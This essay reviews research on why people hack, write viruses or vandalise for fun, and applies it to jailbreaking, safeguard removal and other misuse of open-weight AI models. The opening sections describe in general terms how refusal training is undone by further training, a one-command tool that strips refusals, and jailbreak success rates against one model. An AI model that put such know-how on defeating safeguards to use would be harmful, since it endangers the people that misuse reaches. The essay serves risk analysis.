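# Why people break things for fun, and what that predicts about misuse of open-weight AI models

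## What is misuse of an open-weight model, and what would it mean to do it for fun?

Hacking for fun means breaking into computers, or writing programs that spread or do damage, out of curiosity, for amusement or to impress other people who do the same. The virus writers of the 1980s and 1990s are the best-known example, and researchers have spent decades asking people like them why they did it. People with similar tastes now tinker with AI models too. Some look for wording that gets a chatbot to break its rules. Others download a model, remove the training that makes it refuse certain requests, and post the result for anyone to use. Some people also use AI models to hurt somebody. It is unclear whether the older research helps predict what these newer groups will do, and the question is hard even to pose without some idea of what an AI model is and who controls it after its release.

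### Weights, safeguards and control

A language model consists mostly of its weights, which are billions of numbers set during training. Together, these numbers determine what text the model produces in response to a user's text. Anyone with a copy of the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model, so a developer's main decision about access is whether to release them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review with more than 100 expert advisers, describes a range of options. Some models are used only inside the company. People can use others only through an app or by sending requests from their own programs, and some companies let customers train a model further on the company's machines. With the most open models, anyone can download the weights, and occasionally the training data and code too.

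For most purposes, it is enough to distinguish hosted models from open-weight ones. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users only exchange messages with it. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. Many people call these models "open source", which is a bit loose because most developers don't release the training data and code.

Safeguards are whatever a developer adds to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The most familiar is training the model to refuse. Another is a filter, a separate program that checks what users type and what the model produces. On a hosted model, the two work together. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that the filter is close to useless once the weights are public, because anyone running the model can leave it switched off.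 Refusal training remains in the weights, but a modest amount of further training can undo it.

A developer can also leave dangerous material out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried this with biology texts that might help someone make a weapon. They trained several fairly small models from scratch, then attacked them by training them further on the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with safeguards added after training. Someone who removes such a model's refusals still doesn't get the missing material. But the models could use the information when the researchers supplied it in the conversation.

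The larger difference between hosted and open-weight models is in what the developer can do after release. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, list the powers of a hosted provider: it can monitor use, limit how much any one customer gets and close the accounts of people who misuse the model. A developer that publishes weights gives up all of this. The admission carries some weight because the framework comes partly from Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes powerful open-weight models. (Its co-author is Concordia AI, a group that works on AI safety.)

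Developers also cannot recall an open-weight model as they can a hosted one. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the old version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over three million downloads a month, which the company could not have withdrawn whatever anyone found. Sites that host models can delete their copies, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as a significant barrier to casual malicious users. Deletion does little to stop a determined person, who can look for a copy elsewhere or may already have one.

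Tse and colleagues note that customers can also override a hosted model's safeguards by training it further through the provider's own service. But that training runs on the provider's computers, where the provider has at least a chance of noticing.

### What the open models can do

The best open-weight models are now only a few months behind the best hosted ones. According to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The best publicly available hosted model had reached Kimi's score on a general index of ability 93 days earlier. The lag in hacking is longer, at six to seven months in October according to *Open-weight models*, a collection of measurements by the research institute Epoch AI.

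An open-weight model six months behind the frontier is still very capable. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 about $1,000 worth of computing. Working alone, it produced attacks on six recent releases of the Firefox browser before the fixes had reached users. An attacker could read a victim's files and steal saved passwords just by getting the victim to load a web page.

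Most people could not run a model like that at home, since the largest ones need expensive hardware and some expertise. Hobbyists often alter and share much smaller models. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey of altered models by the AI security firm 10a Labs, found that the most common size was three to eight billion weights, which a laptop or gaming computer can handle. So the three-month lag applies to the best model that anyone may download, and a person with an ordinary computer is further behind. Renting a more powerful machine closes that extra gap.

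### Jailbreaking, removing safeguards and using a model against people

News stories and policy papers often call all of these "misuse". They are different acts, and quite possibly different people commit them.

Jailbreaking means using prompts to get a model to break its rules, without altering the model. Inventing a new jailbreak can take ingenuity and a lot of patience, but copying a published one takes almost no skill. The difficulty also varies widely between models. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against safeguarded Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which makes Claude and competes with Z.ai, so they have a stake in the comparison. Z.ai says, in the framework it wrote with Concordia AI, that vetted security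 partners tried GLM-5.3 first and that the weights were released only after safety evaluations.

A provider can see when someone jailbreaks its hosted model and can close the account, but nobody else has to know when a person jailbreaks a model on their own computer. Either way, the immediate result is text on a screen, which harms no one until a person does something with it. Publishing the jailbreak goes further because it lets strangers use it.

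Removing safeguards means changing a model's weights so that it no longer refuses. The people who do this usually call the result an uncensored model. Until November 2025, making one took a working knowledge of how language models are built. Then, 10a Labs reports, a programmer released a free tool that does the job with a single command, and the number of people publishing altered models grew quickly. The work happens on private machines, where nobody else can watch it, but many makers post their models on public sites under a consistent username, which is how outsiders have been able to count thousands of them. Outsiders can't see what people do with the models after downloading them.

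Removing safeguards does not hurt anybody directly either, but it produces a model that other people can use. Redistributors repackage these altered models to run easily on ordinary computers, which makes the models very hard to get rid of. One of the busiest redistributors lost its account on the main model-sharing site after 10a Labs had collected data, but copies of the models it repackaged are still circulating.

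Using a model against other people includes fraud, harassment, fake sexual images, break-ins and anything worse. How much skill it takes depends on the harm and on how much of the work the model can do. This kind of misuse has a victim, who may notice and go to the police, though neither will necessarily learn that an AI model was involved. If the model was open-weight, its developer has no records of how it was used to give them.

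None of the three acts requires the others. A fraudster can ask an unaltered model for a friendly email to a customer and never mention the fraud. Someone else can spend a month of evenings jailbreaking chatbots and do nothing with the answers except show them to friends. Only harm to other people is misuse in the full sense. Jailbreaking and safeguard removal break a developer's rules, or at least defeat its intentions, and may or may not lead to that harm.

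Open weights also let people divide the work of misuse. Tse and colleagues sort potential users into four tiers by skill and resources: ordinary users, who rely on tools and jailbreaks made by others; skilled developers; professional teams; and groups with resources like those of an AI company. They think what passes between tiers matters more than any tier alone, because a capable group can strip a model's safeguards once and ordinary users can then download the result. The person who removed the safeguards and the person who does the harm may never meet and may have different motives, so we would learn very little about the second person's motives from knowing that the first acted for fun.

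### What counts as fun

An intrinsic motive is a reason to do something because the activity itself is interesting or enjoyable. A status motive is the wish to win recognition or standing among peers. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask whether the person would still do it if nobody could ever find out. Here, "for fun" covers both motives, and a hobbyist is someone who acts mainly from one or the other. Fun in this sense can be harmful, since a person who torments a stranger for amusement is also acting from an intrinsic motive.

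The motives other than fun are mostly familiar from other kinds of wrongdoing: money, revenge, politics and sexual gratification. Hacking researchers list similar motives. In *Hacker types, motivations and strategies*, Chng, Lu and colleagues (2022) reduced the literature to thirteen types of hacker and seven motives: curiosity, recreation, notoriety, financial gain, revenge, ideology and sexual impulses. Curiosity and recreation are intrinsic motives, while notoriety is a matter of status.

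Lists like this identify motives but don't show how common each one is, and the evidence on that is thinner. In *Hackers' Motivations*, Madarie asked a sample of male hackers and potential hackers to rate their reasons, and they rated intellectual challenge and curiosity highest. Those are also the most flattering answers, so they deserve less weight. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, concluded after almost twenty years of such work that hackers fit no single profile and that "we really know very little" about their psychology.

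People can also have mixed motives, so a model can't always be attributed to just one with confidence. Venice.ai, a company that sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored model from the creator of a popular family of them, whom 10a Labs describe as a producer of hobbyist origin. Money was clearly one motive, but the creator had already been making such models and may still have had the same reasons for doing so. Community redistributors then repackaged the commissioned model 73 times, through the same channels that carry hobbyists' work.

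### Five things a motive might predict

The question, then, is how well intrinsic and status motives, as researchers have observed them in people who hacked and wrote viruses, predict jailbreaking, the removal of safeguards and the use of AI models against other people. "Predict" is doing a lot of work in that sentence. A motive might tell us about any of the following:

- How many people try. A motive that is widespread and cheap to satisfy should draw more people than one that depends on a rare grievance.
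- How long they persist. Someone who only wants to know whether a thing is possible can stop once it works, while someone who enjoys the work, or is trying to stay ahead of rivals, has a reason to carry on. Madarie's study bears on this, since it compared people's motives with how often they hacked.
- Whom they hurt. Revenge comes with a target attached. Curiosity doesn't, which could mean that nobody suffers or that the victims are whoever happened to be in the way.
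- How badly they hurt them. *The Hacker Motivations*, a chapter of the book *High-Tech Crimes Revealed*, claims that motive determines how much damage a hacker intends, and that technical ability has very little to do with it. By that account people out for revenge are much more dangerous than people who are exploring.
- What stops them. A closed account or the threat of prosecution might put off someone with a mild interest and merely annoy someone with a grudge. A person who wants recognition might accept it from a legal source.

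A motive could do well on one of these and fail on another. The claim about damage, for instance, concerns what hackers *intend*. A curious person who releases a self-copying program may do far more harm than a vengeful one who breaks into a single computer, because the program can spread to many computers.

Looking only at the share of hobbyists who cause harm can be similarly misleading. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100,000 people strip or jailbreak models for fun and that one in a thousand goes on to hurt somebody. Nearly all the hobbyists would be harmless, but a hundred people would still do harm. How much harm they could do would depend heavily on the models they had.

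## Why do people enjoy breaking things?

People who break things for fun may enjoy finding out how those things fail (curiosity), having others see that they beat them (recognition), or watching someone suffer as a result (cruelty). Recognition is a status motive, while curiosity and cruelty are intrinsic. Only cruelty needs a victim. Most theories of why people enjoy destruction mix these pleasures together, as does much of the evidence.

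### Play, spectacle and getting away with it

Vandals often gain nothing from what they do, so criminologists have looked for other reasons. The best-known list is by the British sociologist Stanley Cohen. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Vandalism* (2014), Cohen thought people damage property to steal something, to gain a tactical advantage (by sabotaging a workplace, for example), to make an ideological point, to take revenge, in play, or out of malice and boredom. Only play and malice closely resemble fun, and the entry's example of play is an accident in which a ball goes through a window. The list doesn't explain why people enjoy breaking things.

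It may also exaggerate how much reasons matter. *Vandalism and Its Prevention*, which draws on British Home Office studies, attributes most vandalism to younger children at play and to restless older teenagers in groups that admire toughness and risk-taking. Most vandalism is petty, and it mainly damages public property, possibly because that is the easier target. If this is right, we would learn more from knowing who a teenager was with and whether there was an unwatched target nearby, such as a bus shelter, than from asking why they did it.

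In *An Aesthetic Theory of School Vandalism*, Allen and Greenberger (1977) proposed that people enjoy destroying an object for the same reasons that they enjoy art, such as complexity and surprise, and reported nine studies of their own. In one experiment on the theory, people watched a film in which three panes of glass each broke at the first blow. For some viewers, the fourth pane also broke at the first blow, while for others it broke at the third. The second group enjoyed the breaking more.

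That is reasonable evidence that uncertainty adds to the pleasure, which is the closest any of these theories comes to describing curiosity. If surprise matters this much, the fun should fade once people know what will happen, and they should move on to something new or harder to break. But the viewers only watched a film, and plenty of people would enjoy it without ever smashing a window. The theory therefore explains why destruction is appealing much better than it explains who does it. A later version adds that destruction makes people feel more in control, which might help explain why some aren't content to watch.

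The sociologist Jack Katz described the pleasure of shoplifting and vandalism as "sneaky thrills". The Los Angeles Times, in *The Seductions of Crime*, reports his view that the threat of being caught is an essential part of the thrill. A little more surveillance could therefore make these crimes more exciting, which complicates efforts to prevent them.

Katz's evidence was fairly weak. *The Pleasures of Predation and Disrepute*, a review of his book, notes that the chapter on sneaky thrills uses college students' descriptions of their own shoplifting. Students who found shoplifting exciting may well have written more than students who just wanted the item. McCarthy (1995), in *Not just for the thrill of it*, found the theory insightful but objected that Katz dwells on the enticements of theft and neglects other well-researched causes, such as wanting the goods. The objection has less force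 for vandalism, where there is usually nothing to take, but the students' accounts were about theft.

### Boredom, risk and company

Psychologists use the term "sensation seeking" for a lasting taste for new and intense experiences and a willingness to take risks to get them. People who score high on this trait probably find destruction attractive but tire of it quickly. Teenagers are the usual example, and a common explanation of teenage vandalism is that teenagers find risks more tempting when their friends are present.

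Some of the better evidence on these ideas comes from economists. *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026) reviews experiments with the "joy of destruction" game, in which two anonymous players each receive money and can destroy some of the other's. They gain nothing by doing so, and in many versions they have to pay for it. In the original experiment, by Abbink and Sadrieh, players destroyed money only 8.5% of the time when the victim would know about it. In another version, the computer also destroyed money at random, so victims couldn't tell who was responsible, and the rate rose to nearly 40%.

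Fear seems to explain much of why two people in five destroyed money. When Abbink and Herrmann ran a single round, more than half of the people who secretly destroyed money expected the other player to do the same to them. A cleaner test is to let only one player destroy money, so that player has no such attack to fear. Two teams found almost no destruction under this rule, while two others found rates of 11% and 15.5%. These results suggest that somewhere between almost nobody and about one in six people will destroy a stranger's money without that excuse.

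Even that group may not enjoy other people's losses. When Müller and colleagues gave players another activity alongside the game, destruction fell significantly, which suggests that some people in laboratories destroy things because they have nothing else to do. The evidence on sensation seeking is mixed. One team found more destruction among people open to new experiences. Another found that willingness to gamble on lotteries made no difference, though someone can seek thrills without liking lotteries.

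Being with other people has a clearer effect. Bauer and colleagues ran the game with over 10,000 people, including adolescents, and destruction rose from roughly 4% to 13% when people decided as part of a group. The increase seems to come from shared blame, since it shrank when the group had to discuss its reasons or others could see what each member did. In an earlier experiment in eastern Slovakia, adolescents who saw their peers destroy money were more than twice as likely to copy them when the victim was Roma as when the victim was from their own ethnic group. This discrimination almost disappeared when their peers behaved peacefully.

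In these experiments, groups gave people anonymity and an example to follow, and being identified mostly put people off. However, the people who might identify a player were usually the victim or the experimenter, who were unlikely to be impressed. We can therefore learn little from the game about people who break things for recognition, like a boy showing off to his friends, because recognition depends on an audience that approves.

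### Enjoying someone else's suffering

Psychologists use "everyday sadism" for the enjoyment of cruelty among ordinary people, as opposed to criminals or sexual sadists. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, tested it by offering 71 psychology students a choice of unpleasant jobs. They could kill bugs, help someone else kill bugs, clean dirty toilets or put up with the pain of ice water. The killing machine was a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching sound, and the bugs were called Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. (A hidden barrier kept them away from the blades.)

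About 27% of the students chose to kill bugs. They had earlier rated their agreement with statements such as "Hurting people is exciting", and the odds of choosing to kill roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in score, after allowing for gender, fear of bugs, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people). High scorers who killed bugs also reported more pleasure afterwards than high scorers who didn't.

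In the second experiment, another 71 students could blast an opponent with loud noise after winning a round of a game. The opponent was fictitious and always appeared to choose not to blast them. When blasting took no extra work, students high in sadism, narcissism or psychopathy did more of it. Some students had to earn each blast by counting letters in pages of nonsense text, and only sadism predicted who did this. This suggests that sadism can make people persist at a tedious task when other unpleasant traits don't.

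The samples were small, though, with only 39 students in the group that had to work. The data from the bug experiment are compatible with anything from a slight effect to an enormous one. The students also chose their own jobs, so we can't be sure that killing bugs caused the extra pleasure.

More recently, researchers have disputed what the questionnaires measure. *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy* tested a later sadism scale from the same research group by asking people to respond to stories of emotional harm. Scores had a correlation of 0.37 with willingness to do something similar but only 0.13 with feeling good about it (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A separate measure of enjoyment accounted for that smaller link. So the scale may be better at identifying people who don't mind hurting others than people who enjoy it. *Blunted startle reactivity in everyday sadism and psychopathy*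 found that high scorers startle less, which is consistent with either interpretation.

The same problem affects the best-known finding about internet trolls, people who provoke and upset strangers online for no obvious gain. Buckels, Trapnell and Paulhus (2014), in *Trolls just want to have fun*, surveyed 1,215 people in two studies. In the first, 5.6% of 418 Americans said trolling was their favourite activity when commenting online. That was nearly one in ten of those who commented at all. In the second, sadism correlated with enjoyment of trolling (r = 0.52) but not significantly with enjoyment of chatting.

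The correlation between sadism and a four-question trolling scale was even higher, at 0.68, but I trust that number less because the two scales partly measure the same thing. The trolling scale covers enjoyment of spoiling games for other players, and the sadism scale covers enjoyment of "making jokes at the expense of others" and torturing characters in games. This overlap is less of a problem for the 0.52 correlation, though that comes from only about 80 people. Narcissism, which includes a craving for attention, had no significant correlation with enjoying trolling, so there is little evidence here that people troll to be admired.

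*Remoteness decreases negative feelings about killing* used a similar fake machine, this time for ladybugs, and found that people felt less bad about killing from further away. Not seeing the victim could therefore remove some of the distress that holds most people back. It also keeps sadists from seeing the suffering they are thought to enjoy, unless the victim complains where they can see it.

### Wanting everything to burn

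Some people seem to want destruction on a much larger scale. In *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) define a need for chaos as a desire for a new beginning through the destruction of the established order. They attribute it mainly to concerns about status. People who crave dominance and feel that they are losing their place in society have little to gain from the current hierarchy, so they would like to upset it.

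They tested this in eight American surveys with 10,921 participants, using seven statements such as "Sometimes I just feel like destroying beautiful things". Most people disagreed with most of the statements, and in one survey the average score was 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. People who scored one standard deviation higher were about 10 percentage points more willing to share hostile rumours about politicians, with a range of 4 to 19 across the samples. High scorers shared rumours about both parties. They were slightly more likely than others to say they wanted to amuse their friends, and more likely by about the same amount to say they wanted to mobilise people against groups they disliked.

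How many people are like this depends on what counts. The researchers have put the share at around 20%, but PsyPost, in *Need for chaos study shows some people only support disruptive activism* (2022), quotes them cautioning that a considerable fraction of these people want to rebuild society without violence. Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, found a similar split among 817 German speakers. Wanting to rebuild and enjoying destruction were strongly correlated but distinguishable, and three quarters of participants scored below 2 out of 7 on enjoyment. Only one of the three statements used to measure enjoyment is about destroying beautiful things. The other two are about needing chaos to avoid boredom and getting a kick out of natural disasters abroad.

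A bigger problem is that these are survey answers, and Fitz, Stecula and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mindset to gain* that nobody knows whether they translate into behaviour. They asked two samples of about 3,000 Americans to choose between a safe and a risky deal affecting six million jobs. People who simply wanted destruction should have gambled however the deals were described. The highest scorers were more inclined to gamble when the deals were described as saving jobs, and more cautious when they were described as losing jobs.

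Other studies disagree about how much the need for chaos matters compared with ordinary partisan hatred. *Partisan Polarization Is the Primary Psychological Motivation behind Political Fake News Sharing* (Osmundsen, Bor and colleagues, including Petersen, 2021) reached the conclusion in its title by studying Twitter. PsyPost's *The need for chaos is linked to the sharing of conspiracy theories* (2023) describes a different team's finding that partisanship didn't robustly predict who shares conspiracy theories. Need for chaos is probably a real attitude, but it is weak evidence that many people would destroy things for pleasure.

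### A prank that deletes files

Suppose a student writes a program that fills his flatmate's screen with dancing hamsters and, while she watches them, deletes her coursework. He says it was a joke. We can work out what kind of joke it was by changing one fact at a time.

If he would have been just as happy running the program on his own old laptop, he was mostly curious. If he would have lost interest on learning that he could never tell his friends, he wanted recognition. If he would have been disappointed to hear that his flatmate had a backup, he wanted her to suffer.

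Real pranksters often don't fit neatly under one heading. A prank usually needs a victim's reaction, so the student may have wanted ten seconds of panic and be horrified that the coursework is really gone. He intended a mild, limited cruelty, and the damage went further. Or he may have told nobody and enjoyed wondering whether she would work out who did it. This is Katz's sneaky thrill, which doesn't fit well under any of the three headings because he has beaten someone but has no audience except himself.

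The flatmate has lost her coursework in every version, but his motive affects what would have satisfied him instead. If he was curious, a spare machine could have been enough, and if he wanted recognition, so could an audience that applauds something harmless. Cruelty is harder to redirect, although violent games may partly satisfy some people. Motive also matters when someone strips the safeguards from an AI model on their own computer. They can satisfy their curiosity privately, but if they want recognition, they have a reason to publish the result.

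## Why did people hack and write viruses when there was no money in it?

Virus writers in the 1990s could also choose between keeping their work private and publishing it. A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other files and spreads when people share them. There was rarely any money in writing one then, so many people in the antivirus industry assumed that virus writers must be malicious or disturbed. Sarah Gordon, a researcher who became interested in viruses after one infected her computer, asked the writers themselves why they did it.

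### Four virus writers

Gordon had spent years in the online groups where virus writers talked to each other, and she ran a dial-up bulletin board, an early online forum, where some of them were active. For *The Generic Virus Writer* (1994), she sent a questionnaire to 47 virus writers and got 18 back. Another 43 people from the same circles wouldn't fill in the form but agreed to talk about their histories and motives. Three were hostile. In *Changing the Way the World Thinks about Computer Security* (2004), written under her later name, Ford, she recalled threats to break her kneecaps and to set off a bomb in her mouth.

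The questionnaire covered friends, parents, work and ways of settling arguments. It also tested moral reasoning, using a scale by the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg. At stage 1, people obey rules to avoid punishment, and at stage 2 they behave well to get something in return. At stage 3 they care about good intentions and other people's approval. At stage 4 they think everyone has a duty to keep society's rules, and at stage 5 they judge the rules by whether they serve the general welfare. At stage 6 they act on universal principles of their own, but this stage may be hypothetical, since no group seems to reach it consistently.

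Gordon placed people on the scale using Kohlberg's story about Heinz, whose wife is dying. A pharmacist charges $2,000 for a drug that might save her. Heinz can raise only half the money, so he steals the drug. Gordon was more interested in people's reasons than in whether they thought Heinz was right.

She then described in detail four people who had written viruses found in the wild, that is, spreading on real users' computers.

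The adolescent was 16, lived with both parents in a comfortable home, and was polite and thoughtful whenever he wrote to Gordon. He had written twenty-odd viruses and believed that three or four had reached the wild. He thought destructive code was unethical and felt "almost sorry" for the people he infected. He thought Heinz could steal the drug because it was for a good cause, which put him at stage 2. Gordon considered that normal for his age. This seems a little generous, since she also reports that stage 2 accounted for 80% of the moral judgements of ten-year-olds in Kohlberg's research.

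The college student was 18, practised martial arts, saw his girlfriend every day and had read Kant, Mill and Aristotle. He had started at about 15, after coming across a virus called Stoned. He agreed with Mill that people should be free as long as they harm nobody, and admitted that he sometimes failed at this. He admired two other virus writers because they were skilled and their main viruses weren't destructive. His answers put him at stage 4, slightly above average.

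The adult had a professional job and a middling income. Hypocrisy made him angry, and he gave the example of a district attorney who attacks pornography at election time and then drops the case. He called virus writing a pointless exercise but still distributed viruses, which he said was "not illegal". He was at stage 4, which Gordon considered low for an adult. The adults in her comparison group, who had never written viruses, reached stage 5, but none of the adult virus writers did. The evidence that adult virus writers were morally behind is weak, though, because she gives no size for the comparison group and says in a footnote that adult men are typically at stage 4 and only sometimes at 5.

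The fourth was a student who had already stopped writing viruses. He said he had been shy at school and that his parents were controlling and preoccupied with performance. He had volunteered at a library and a hospital. He began writing viruses out of curiosity, and his output was "directly proportional to my level of boredom". He quit because he was busy and there wasn't much left to do with viruses. When Gordon asked whether his viruses had been destructive, he replied, "They can't be!" He also resented undeserved reputations, and had written an exposé of a better-known virus writer whose code he thought was poor.

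Gordon concluded that there was no "generic" virus writer. In Frontline's interview *Studying the Psychology of Virus Writers and Hackers*, she said the only thing they seemed to share was "a love of writing viruses". They didn't share an enemy, since the teenagers and students barely had one and the adults tended to name society. The only specific targets they mentioned were antivirus companies.

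Gordon's few well-documented exceptions are enough to refute the claim that all virus writers are malicious delinquents, but we can't tell from them how common such exceptions were. She called her research "by no means definitive". She also warned that people's moral reasoning about a story does not predict what they will do. The adolescent, for example, disapproved of destructive code and felt sorry for his victims, but kept releasing viruses.

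### What virus writers said for themselves

*Virus Writers*, a three-part series by Gordon (1999), collected the justifications that virus writers gave in public. They said they were doing research and that information should be free. They said they never forced anyone to download a virus, so any damage was the fault of whoever used it. They also pointed out that antivirus companies would have no business without them. Gordon answered that store detectives would have no jobs without shoplifters, and nobody thinks well of shoplifters for that.

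One active virus writer was more candid with her. He said that people who claimed to write viruses for "educational purposes" were lying, as he had been when he said it himself. He agreed that releasing viruses was irresponsible and didn't know why he put his on a web page. Viruses had fascinated him ever since one infected his own computer. His best explanation was that writing them was a hobby, like tennis or stamp collecting, and that he felt bad if he went without it for a while. He also spent a lot of time helping strangers remove infections.

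His account is believable partly because it is so unflattering. It also shows a limit of using questionnaires to study motives. He had often wondered why he wrote viruses and had never worked it out, so a questionnaire was unlikely to reveal the reason.

Gordon lists many other motives. Virus writers dedicated viruses to women they loved (one contains a declaration of love to Ivana in Serbo-Croatian), marked territory for their groups and made political points. Some wrote viruses partly because people told them not to. In the early days, a few antivirus researchers insulted virus writers by saying they were too stupid to make a virus that did some particular thing. Soon a virus would appear that did it, or was at least an attempt at it.

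### An older crowd by 1999

If most virus writers were ordinary young people, they should grow out of it, as most delinquents do. Gordon called this "ageing out" and stayed in touch with her subjects to see whether it happened. In 1999, she reported that the student had stopped and the former virus writer hadn't gone back, but she still only expected the adolescent to stop. Her doctoral document says that all three young people aged out and cites a follow-up from 1996, which is hard to reconcile with her uncertainty three years later. It is probably safer to count only two, and even three people would be a tiny sample.

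The population did not shrink as people aged out, because new teenagers kept arriving. They rediscovered the old justifications, so Gordon heard the same arguments year after year from people who thought those arguments were new.

Virus writers did get older, though. Early groups were mostly young men from their mid-teens to early twenties. In one well-known group in 1999, the average age was 23 and the oldest member was 33. Gordon had also spoken to virus writers in their forties. The groups had become more international too. Gordon cites the Codebreakers, who reportedly had seven members in Europe, three in the United States and one in Australia.

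Some of the older newcomers barely thought of themselves as virus writers. They included people who altered a virus at work to see whether the antivirus software would still catch it, and ordinary users who experimented with viruses hidden in documents. Gordon suspected that easier technology and a growing sense that experimenting with viruses was "less wrong" both played a part. She thought there were bound to be more malicious people online because many more people were online, not because people had become more malicious.

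In spring 1999 a virus called Melissa spread widely, and suspicion fell on a virus writer known as VicodinES. Another virus writer told Gordon in his defence that he hated destructive viruses and "just loves to annoy people". By that account, VicodinES wanted a reaction from other people, which makes him more like the student who wants ten seconds of panic from his flatmate than the hobbyist who only wants to see whether his program works.

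### Hackers, boredom and company

People who broke into computers generally looked down on virus writers. Gordon told Frontline that this was mostly because viruses did indiscriminate damage and took little skill. The same act could be an achievement in one group and an embarrassment in another, so we can't predict much from someone's desire for status unless we know whose approval they want.

The sociologists Tim Jordan and Paul Taylor focused on such groups. In their 1998 article on the sociology of hackers, they treated hacking as the activity of a community with its own values, not as a symptom of individual disturbance. The motives hackers described to them included compulsion, curiosity, the dullness of life offline, power over important systems and recognition from peers. Taylor interviewed dozens of hackers, including Kevin Mitnick, one of the most famous. *Was Janet really 'raped'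 by a nerd?*, in Times Higher Education, reported that Taylor believed most of them acted from curiosity, not malice.

Xu and colleagues later traced the same process through individual lives. For *Why Computer Talents Become Computer Hackers*, they interviewed six young hackers in China between December 2009 and March 2010. All six were very bright, and their teachers respected them. Most had taken to computers early, through games or by taking things apart. "Frank" got a computer with antivirus software in middle school, and within his first year there he broke into the software to see how it worked.

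Their first break-ins usually had a practical purpose. "Brian" wanted to keep playing games after the computer lab teacher cut off the internet, so he learned to turn it back on remotely. "Chris" liked a girl at his high school but was too shy to ask where she lived. He spent a semester learning how to get into the school's registration system and found her address there.

The study classifies both cases under "innocent motives". That fits Brian well enough. Chris meant no harm either, but the girl whose address he secretly looked up might not have thought it innocent. People who hack out of curiosity are often curious about a particular person, and they tend to leave that person out of their own accounts.

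The hackers were bored at university. "Adam" said that many of his courses meant little to him and that students like him had "more time to kill". Frank had dreamed of studying high-energy physics but ended up in electrical engineering, and he read every book on hacking in one section of the college library. They also found company through hacking. Adam joined an online group where students from all over the country swapped ideas and sometimes organised attacks together. Frank founded a security club, many of whose first members were victims of hacking. Some members later began stealing exam papers from professors' computers. When Frank came back to give lectures after graduating, as many as 300 or 400 people sometimes came.

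Schools rarely punished any of this. The six won programming competitions, and Adam said the teacher who ran the school's systems was "like a brother". Chris got caught, helped redesign the security he had beaten, and was safe from then on.

Based on these interviews, Xu and colleagues argue that curiosity gets young people started, while weak security, tolerant schools and other hackers keep them going. Their own sense of right and wrong is the main thing that restrains them. The researchers doubt the common explanations that hackers are morally confused adolescents or that they lack self-control. Only two of the six interviewees said they gave little thought to long-term goals.

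This account is plausible, but the study can't really test it because it had no comparison group of equally clever, equally bored students who left the same easy targets alone. There must have been many such students. The six had all got into leading universities and were all only children, and the researchers suggest that the schools' tolerance may be unusual. The interviews are better evidence of how hacking can develop than of why these six took it up when their classmates didn't.

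### Teenagers in trouble with the police

The UK's National Crime Agency, which investigates serious and organised crime, has studied a less privileged group. Its *Pathways Into Cyber Crime* (2017) draws on intelligence, earlier academic work and interviews with young offenders, though the agency acknowledges that the number of interviews was fairly small.

The average age of those interviewed and arrested was 17, compared with 37 in the agency's drugs cases, according to BBC News in *Free hacking tools 'help young into cyber-crime'*. Many were teenagers who seemed unlikely to steal or commit fraud offline, and few were trying to make money directly from hacking. Their main motives were the sense of accomplishment from completing a challenge and the wish to prove themselves to their peers, according to the agency's announcement, which the blogger Dissent (2017) reposted in *Young cyber criminals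 motivated by peer respect and accomplishment*.

Individual offenders emphasized different motives. One had run booters, cheap services that knock a person or website offline by flooding the connection with traffic. He said curiosity drove him and he wanted to understand the best cheats and modifications for games. Another, who had hacked into a US government website, told investigators, "I did it to impress the people in the hacking community," according to the Fox News article *Young adults drawn to life of cybercrime, report says*.

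The National Crime Agency found much the same motives when it returned to the subject five years later. Its *Youth Pathways into Cyber Crime in the UK* (2022) describes a common route into cyber crime. Someone knocks a young gamer offline mid-game. The gamer wants to know how it was done, finds a video that explains it, and does it to others, partly for revenge and partly to win. Because curiosity also plays a part, it would be rather arbitrary to pick one of these as the motive.

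Those who went further seemed to do so largely for company. The agency thinks that belonging and "kudos" probably kept young people learning and offending, especially if they felt isolated offline. Most young offenders stopped early. Of 67 young people involved in booter-style attacks, eight went on to more serious computer crime.

The 2022 assessment also shows that even official knowledge of these teenagers can be uncertain. In one paragraph, the agency writes that most gamers who use such services don't know they are committing a crime, but in another it puts the number who don't know at "a minority". This matters for motive because a teenager who thinks booting is part of the game isn't rebelling or getting a thrill from breaking the law.

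More recently, the National Crime Agency has used police records to analyse reoffending among people referred to its prevention programme from December 2017 to April 2025. Such records help show who got into trouble again, but they provide little evidence of why anyone started.

### Telling the motives apart

Curiosity, challenge, boredom, belonging and status appear as motives in almost all of this research, often in the same person. They are still worth separating, as with the student's prank, because different things satisfy them.

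People stop being curious about a system once they understand it. After Frank learned how his antivirus software worked, he needed something else to be curious about. The former virus writer in Gordon's study had likewise satisfied their curiosity about viruses in general.

People who want a challenge care more about difficulty than about the answer. When Chris arrived at university, most of the personal computers had almost no protection, so he went for the servers instead. Similarly, the virus writers responded to insults by building what they supposedly couldn't, though wounded pride was obviously also a motive. Better security may discourage the curious but attract people like Chris, much as viewers of the breaking-glass film enjoyed the pane that took three blows.

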